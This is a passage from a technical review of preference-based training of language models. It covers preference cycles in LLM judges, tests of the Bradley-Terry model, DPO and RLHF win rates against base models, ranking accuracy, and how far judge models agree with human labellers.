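In the earlier example with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65, the log-odds around the triangle summed to 0.634 instead of zero. With n labels per pair, the standard error of this sum is about 3.65/√n, so each pair would need about 130 labels for the sum to be two standard errors from zero. Recent datasets have three to five. Averaging over many prompts would reduce the number needed per pair, but only if every prompt had at least three responses and several labels on each pair. A strong cycle, such as the one with three probabilities of 0.9, could be detected with a handful of labels per pair.

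### Cycles among language models

Language models can label many more pairs than people can, which makes it easier to test for cycles. Xu and colleagues took three models' responses to each AlpacaEval prompt and had a judge compare all three pairs. They averaged the judge's preferences over both orders of the responses in each pair, then counted the prompts on which those preferences were not transitive.

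| Gaps in quality between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Large between best and middle, and between middle and worst | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large between best and middle only | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Large between middle and worst only | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small throughout | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Coin tosses would produce cycles on 25% of prompts, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent, and its contradictions were most common when the three models were similar in quality. Some contradictions remained when the order of the responses did not change any winner, so order effects cannot be the only cause.

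Xu and colleagues also measured how large these violations are, since the count treats small and large ones alike. If A beats B and B beats C, the preferences are non-transitive whether A beats C with probability 0.49 or 0. They used the Bradley-Terry model to predict each preference probability from the other two. For GPT-4-Turbo, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities was about the same as between 50% and 90%. A fitted model would have a smaller error, because it would spread the contradiction over all three pairs. But the result still suggests that the Bradley-Terry model can be quite inaccurate for individual prompts.

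Simple remedies had mixed results. Averaging over both orders of the responses, rather than choosing one at random, made GPT-4-Turbo's judgements more transitive. A checklist of criteria helped slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced order effects but made non-transitive preferences more common, and allowing ties worsened both problems.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model repeatedly compared all pairs among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C.

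They measured the average shortfall from this condition and subtracted the amount expected by chance. In our example with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65, the shortfall is 0.05, and in the cycle of 0.9s it is 0.8. With the prompt wording and order fixed, the models' excess shortfalls ranged from 0.0002 to 0.092, and about half were 0.03 or less. The violations were small on average, but every excess was statistically significant.

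An average violation rate can hide where violations are concentrated. DeepSeek-R1 14B violated the condition on 5.7% of triples of cities, but on 13.8% of those that included Denver. In the sacrifice task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but chose the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin.

Chawla and colleagues say that no single ordering, with any independent noise, can explain their results. This claim is slightly too strong, because their estimate of the shortfall due to chance relies on an approximation that is most accurate when scores are close together. Error in the approximation is unlikely to account for the larger values, though. A more serious limitation for DPO is that the items were not responses to prompts. Neither this test nor Xu and colleagues' covers the largest current models, which may be more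 consistent.

### Bradley-Terry against more general models

Even if a dataset violates the Bradley-Terry model, a more general model may not predict new labels any better. Tang and colleagues tested this on about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena comparisons among 129 language models. They split the data in half and used one half to build extra predictors for the other. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, these predictors would not help.

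A test using predictors designed to capture cyclic patterns rejected the Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.001), but a test using predictors based on each model's rating did not. An additional test, which allowed the choice of opponents to depend on earlier results, also rejected Bradley-Terry.

The violation had almost no effect on predictions. Tang and colleagues processed the comparisons in order, predicting each result before using it to update the ratings. The table gives the average logistic loss, which would be 0.693 for a constant prediction of 50%.

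| Method | What it can represent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | One score, logistic link | 0.6607 |
| TrueSkill | One score, normal link | 0.6611 |
| Elo2k | Several numbers per model, including cycles | 0.6611 |
| Pairwise | A separate probability for every pair | 0.6619 |

The pairwise method has to estimate 8,256 probabilities, and its loss includes its early mistakes. But with an average of about 23,000 comparisons per model, a large cyclic pattern should have given the more flexible methods an advantage. Elo and TrueSkill also have similar losses, which suggests that the exact form of the link function matters little.

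Chawla and colleagues found more benefit from using a flexible model. They predicted the labels on held-out pairs with either a single Bradley-Terry model or a mixture of up to five. The mixture usually did as well or better. Its advantage was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

Chatbot Arena's data are only indirect evidence about DPO, because each score describes a whole model averaged over many users and prompts, while DPO needs a score for each response to a given prompt. Averaging over prompts can create violations of Bradley-Terry, just as pooling labels from different people can, and it can also hide them. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of their 20 models, although GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts in their four main tests. The overall departures from Bradley-Terry were mild.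 In their example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but its actual win rate was 72%.

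## Win rates of trained models against their base models

For most trained models, we cannot compare the observed win rate with a predicted one, because nobody knows the true preference probabilities. Zhang and Ranganath solved this problem by using one language model, the oracle, both to label the training pairs and to judge the results.

### An experiment with a known label process

They used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and responses from two datasets, HH and OpenAssistant. For each dataset, the procedure was as follows:

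1. Fine-tune Pythia-2.8B on all the responses, preferred and rejected alike, to make the base model.
2. Train the oracle, another copy of Pythia-2.8B, to read a prompt with two responses and predict which one won.
3. Replace the original labels with the oracle's.
4. Train the base model on the new labels, using DPO, RLHF or fine-tuning on the winners.
5. Have the oracle compare the trained model's responses with the base model's on 100 test prompts.

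The first step trains the base model to imitate the responses in the pairs, so those responses should resemble its own output. This is roughly the condition under which DPO's optimum beats the base model at least half the time, whatever the preferences are.

The oracle matched 68.8% of held-out labels, so it only roughly approximates human preferences. This inaccuracy does not affect the comparison with theory, because the oracle defines what counts as better throughout. Zhang and Ranganath also multiplied the oracle's log-odds by five to imitate a judge with stronger preferences. This raises a preference probability of 0.60 to 0.88, and one of 0.70 to 0.99.

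RLHF requires a learned model of the oracle's preferences. A Bradley-Terry score model had an accuracy of 82.8% on OpenAssistant and 81.4% on HH. A pairwise model, which takes both responses as input together and can represent cyclic preferences, had an accuracy of 80.5% on OpenAssistant and 85.2% on HH. Zhang and Ranganath expected the Bradley-Terry model to do better on OpenAssistant, where volunteers ranked the responses. But the labels in this experiment came from the oracle, whose preferences can be inconsistent on either dataset.

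On OpenAssistant, fine-tuning on the preferred responses produced win rates close to the predicted ones. DPO's win rates were also close to the predictions when β was large, but were lower than predicted when β was small. RLHF's win rates were much lower than predicted. The optimal policy's win rate should rise steadily as β falls, but the observed win rates for DPO and RLHF did not.

Part of DPO's shortfall could come from the prediction, which is based on the assumption that the oracle's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they do not, the optimal policy for DPO differs somewhat from the predicted one. This cannot be the main explanation for RLHF's shortfall, because Zhang and Ranganath also trained a version of RLHF that maximised the oracle's own log-odds, and it performed even worse, although the predicted policy is optimal for that objective by construction.

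### RLHF with and without the Bradley-Terry model

They then varied the RLHF objective. Each version maximised an average of the preference probability, its logarithm or its log-odds, minus a KL penalty. The probabilities came from the Bradley-Terry model, the pairwise model or the oracle. With four values of β and two datasets, this gave 72 win rates against the base model. The table shows the versions that maximised log-odds:

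| Dataset | Source of preferences | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Bradley-Terry (standard RLHF) | 54.6% | 69.4% | 63.9% | 70.5% |
| HH | Pairwise model | 69.2% | 48.7% | 42.0% | 69.2% |
| HH | Oracle | 48.6% | 50.3% | 55.1% | 42.0% |
| OpenAssistant | Bradley-Terry (standard RLHF) | 58.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| OpenAssistant | Pairwise model | 48.7% | 65.1% | 54.2% | 62.0% |
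| OpenAssistant | Oracle | 46.2% | 53.7% | 44.3% | 49.6% |

Standard RLHF beat the base model in all eight settings, but 19 of the full set of 72 versions lost to it. The average win rate was almost the same with the Bradley-Terry model (57.6%) as with the pairwise model (58.0%), which allows for cycles in preferences. It was lower (53.6%) with the oracle, which has perfect knowledge of the judge's preferences.

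The likely reason is that training often failed to reach the optimum. Standard RLHF maximises the response's score. Subtracting the score of a fresh response from the base model does not change the optimum, because the subtracted term does not depend on the policy, so the win rate should stay the same if training reaches the optimum. Yet the subtraction lowered the win rate from 70.5% to 51.8% on HH with β = 0.001, and raised it from 66.7% to 73.1% on OpenAssistant with β = 0.1.

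The oracle may have done badly for a similar reason. Multiplying its log-odds by five makes some of them extreme, which adds noise to each training step. The average win rate was 60.3% when the objective was the oracle's preference probability, which cannot exceed 1, and 48.7% when the objective was its log-odds.

Zhang and Ranganath found that lower training loss was associated with a higher win rate (p = 0.00008), but found no clear association for the source of the preferences (p = 0.97) or β (p = 0.13). If the training-loss test included all 72 versions, its p-value corresponds to a rank correlation with a magnitude of about 0.45, so training loss leaves much of the variation in win rate unexplained. The test also pools losses from different objectives, which may not be on the same scale.

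These results come from one small model and two datasets, and all 72 versions are forms of RLHF. Unlike RLHF, DPO has no separate preference model to replace and no noise from sampling responses during training. The experiment also had little power to detect harm from the Bradley-Terry assumption, because the Bradley-Terry and pairwise models had similar accuracy. A dataset with strong preference cycles might give a different result.

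Avoiding a preference model does not necessarily raise the achievable win rate either. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) propose a method that assumes no such model. They prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible policy, it recovers the distribution of preferred responses. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses targets the same distribution, whose win rate against the base model cannot exceed two thirds when the pairs come from that model.

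### Why a lower loss can mean a lower win rate

In the RLHF experiments, a lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate. DPO's loss predicts win rate less reliably, and Zhang and Ranganath identify two reasons for this.

The loss depends on the recorded pairs, while the win rate depends on the responses the trained model gives. In the earlier example where labellers never saw response C, policies with the same loss had win rates ranging from 13% to 58%. Drawing the pairs from the base model does not fully solve this, because the trained model may give responses that the base model rarely or never gives.

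The other reason is that the DPO loss and the win rate measure different things, which would be true even if we drew fresh responses from the current model throughout training. The DPO loss measures how well the policy's implied preference probabilities match the true ones, so it penalises overconfidence. The win rate depends only on the true probability that the model's responses are preferred to the base model's.

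We can see the effect in the earlier example with a poor, a fair and a good response, using pairs from the base model and β = 1:

| Policy | Poor | Fair | Good | DPO loss | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| DPO optimum | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.581 | 63.2% |
| Overconfident policy | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 0.766 | 74.4% |

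The overconfident policy has the highest win rate of the three, but a higher loss than the untrained model. It implies that judges prefer the good response 99.8% of the time, when the true figure is 88%, so its loss is very high on the 12% of records where the poor response won. If one response in each pair came from the trained model instead, the losses would be 0.548 for DPO's optimum and 0.758 for the overconfident policy, and the order of the losses would not change.

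A developer might still prefer DPO's optimum here, because the overconfident policy is much further from the base model. But the loss does not simply trade off win rate against distance. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, described earlier, the policy with the lower loss has a lower win rate and is further from the base model.

They suggest this gap could explain why developers have had success stopping DPO after one pass through the data, or choosing among saved versions by win rate, even when the loss showed no sign of overfitting.

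### Ranking accuracy

Another common measure of DPO's progress is ranking accuracy, the share of recorded pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues found ranking accuracies below 60% for most of the preference-trained models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO.

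They compared these values with an idealised accuracy, the share of pairs that the optimum of DPO or RLHF would rank correctly. They calculated it from the earlier formula for the log-probability gap at the optimum, δ_ref + Δ/β, taking Δ to be the log-odds of the raters' votes. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, Zephyr 7B DPO and Tulu 2 DPO 7B each ranked 42% of pairs correctly, while their median idealised accuracy over a range of β values was 99%. Adjusting the probabilities for response length raised the observed accuracies to 54% and 53% and lowered the idealised ones to 98% and 97%.

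The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. When all raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the winner's share of the votes just below 1, which makes Δ/β very large when β is small. But a few raters will often agree by chance. The formula also describes a model trained to the optimum on the pairs in question, but the tested models may have learned from other data.

Their evidence from training is more direct. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH and followed 1,000 training pairs. When the held-out loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the base model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in training loss came from widening the gap between the two responses in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

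Chen and colleagues explain this by calculating how low the loss on a pair must fall before its ranking changes. Suppose the base model's log-probability for the losing response is higher than its log-probability for the winning response by c. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.313 for c = 10 and 0.0067 for c = 50. Yang and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, suggest that gaps of this size are common.

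DPO can improve a model and still leave it with a low ranking accuracy. In the earlier example with β = 4, the model ranks every pair wrongly but still beats its base model.

Chen and colleagues also measured win rates during training, with GPT-4 as the judge. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, as we would expect from the earlier result that small steps which lower the loss also raise the win rate. Later, as the model's parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting. Chen and colleagues suggest that widening the gaps between recorded responses eventually damaged the model's ability to write well.

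They then varied the weight of the base model's log-ratio in the DPO loss from zero to twice its usual value. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the weight was larger. This supports the idea that ranking accuracy is informative about win rate mainly when the trained model stays close to the base model, although all the win-rate tests used Pythia-2.8B and one dataset.

*AMaPO* (2025) still uses ranking accuracy to analyse training because measuring win rates takes a lot of resources. It cites Chen and colleagues for the link between ranking accuracy and performance when a model is close to its base model. For most DPO-style methods, it also treats ranking accuracy as equivalent to whether the implicit scores are in the right order. This is not true of DPO itself, because its implicit scores measure changes from the base model.

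### When the judge is not the labeller

In Zhang and Ranganath's experiment, the oracle supplied the labels and judged the results. In most published tests, the judge is a language model whose preferences may differ from the labellers'. Write p_L for the labellers' preference probability and p_J for the judge's. The same two models then have two win rates:

W_L(π, π_ref) = E[p_L(y ≻ y' | x)] and W_J(π, π_ref) = E[p_J(y ≻ y' | x)],

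with y from the trained model and y' from the base model. The guarantee for pairs from the base model applies only to W_L. For a single prompt, the covariance formula gives

W_J(π, π_ref) = 1/2 + Cov(g(y), B_J(y)) / E[g(y)],

where B_J is the Borda score according to the judge. The factor g, by which DPO multiplies the base model's probabilities, comes from the labellers' preferences. If DPO favours responses that the judge dislikes, the covariance is negative and the judge will prefer the base model.

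For example, suppose the base model gives a short accurate answer with probability 0.4, a long accurate one with probability 0.2 and a long inaccurate one with probability 0.4. Labellers care only about accuracy, and give these answers scores of 1, 1 and 0. The judge likes length and gives them scores of 0, 1.2 and 1. With pairs from the base model and β = 1, the optimum has the following win rates:

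| Source of training labels | Win rate according to labellers | Win rate according to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 54.7% | 47.2% |
| Judge | 47.6% | 55.4% |

The labellers' preferences and the judge's preferences each follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Training on the labellers' preferences makes the model more accurate, but the main change the judge detects is that the model's answers are shorter. Training on the judge's preferences makes the answers longer and more often wrong.

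A judge's win rate can differ from the win rate among people even if the judge always picks the response that most people prefer. Suppose that 55% of people prefer the trained model's response on 70% of prompts, but only 20% prefer it on the rest. The model's win rate is 44.5% among people but 70% according to the judge. To match the win rate among people, the judge needs to estimate what share of them prefer each response.

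*Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained language-model judges to predict these proportions and tested them by comparing two versions of Google's Gemma model on 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The trained judges' predictions were closer to the win rate from human votes.

Researchers often train on preferences from one judge and measure win rates with another. Imai and colleagues trained on human preferences but used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, citing a high correlation between AlpacaEval win rates and human judgements. Such a correlation shows that a judge can rank models that differ widely in quality, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can compare one model before and after DPO, where the main difference may be length or style.

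*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) similarly uses GPT-4o to compare models before and after DPO. GPT-4o is asked which response is more "harmless" or more "human-like", depending on the dataset, with the responses in random order. Stating the criterion may bring the judge's choices closer to what the labels were meant to measure, but the original labellers may have interpreted that criterion differently or considered other qualities.

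### How closely judges match people

LLM judges often disagree with people about individual pairs. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compares GPT-4.1's verdicts with human votes on the same Chatbot Arena responses. When both chose a winner, they agreed on 2,298 pairs and disagreed on 1,102, an agreement rate of 68%. GPT-4.1 declared ties in only about 4% of the single-turn comparisons, which increased the number of reversed verdicts.

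*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reports similar rates of agreement with humans, 69.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 69.2% for GPT-4o. Part of the disagreement is unavoidable because people also disagree with each other. If 70% of people prefer the same response in each pair, a judge that always picks that response will agree with a randomly chosen person only 70% of the time.

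The direction of a judge's errors affects a win rate more than their number. Errors that favour the trained model as often as the base model cancel out in the average, but if the judge prefers long answers and DPO has made answers longer, most errors will favour the trained model. The agreement rate can be the same in both cases. The difference between the two win rates is the average of p_J − p_L over the compared pairs, so a developer can estimate it by asking people to judge a random sample of those pairs.

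Adding a second language model as a judge is less informative. *Sentence-level Reward Model* repeats its evaluation with GPT-4o and finds its method still does better than the alternatives, but language models may share preferences that people do not have. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the correlation between language models' ratings was about 0.09 to 0.15 higher than their correlation with people's ratings.

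Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that language-model judges also favour models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model in the same family, or from a model that inherits from the judge or that the judge inherits from. They conclude that this bias is harder to detect than these judges' other known biases.

If the same language model labels the DPO training pairs and judges the results, p_J and p_L are the same, and we should expect a win rate above one half whether or not people prefer the trained model.

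Few studies compare a DPO model with its base using both human and language-model judges. *PolyAlign* (2026) does so while testing how well models reproduce the way different groups of people write. Its language-model judges generally rated two fine-tuned models above both the base model and the DPO model. Llama rated a DPO variant meant to preserve variety close to the fine-tuned models, but Qwen rated it much lower for usefulness and for matching the human responses. Because of this disagreement, *PolyAlign* treats human evaluation as its main evidence. The ratings are of individual models, so they do not directly give a win rate of DPO against its base.

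### Labels based on which model wrote the response

Developers can also change how the labels arise. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares two ways of making preference data for DPO. In the first, several models answer each prompt and a language model ranks the answers. In the second, which takes fewer resources, two models from the same family answer each prompt, and the larger model's answer is always labelled as preferred.

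Training on the cheaper labels consistently gave worse results across model families and sizes, even though these labels should suit DPO's assumptions well. A Bradley-Terry score is an exact fit when winners and losers are drawn independently from two fixed models.

A score can fit such labels just by distinguishing between the two models. In some cases, stylistic features alone separated the winners from the losers almost perfectly. DPO can then lower its loss by training the model to imitate the larger model's style, even if the model doesn't learn what makes a response better.

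The two methods also use different responses, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* attributes much of the difference to the variety of models that wrote the responses, and finds that using more models improves performance. When the models come from several families, their size no longer predicts which response is better, so the paper groups them by benchmark results to construct the pairs.
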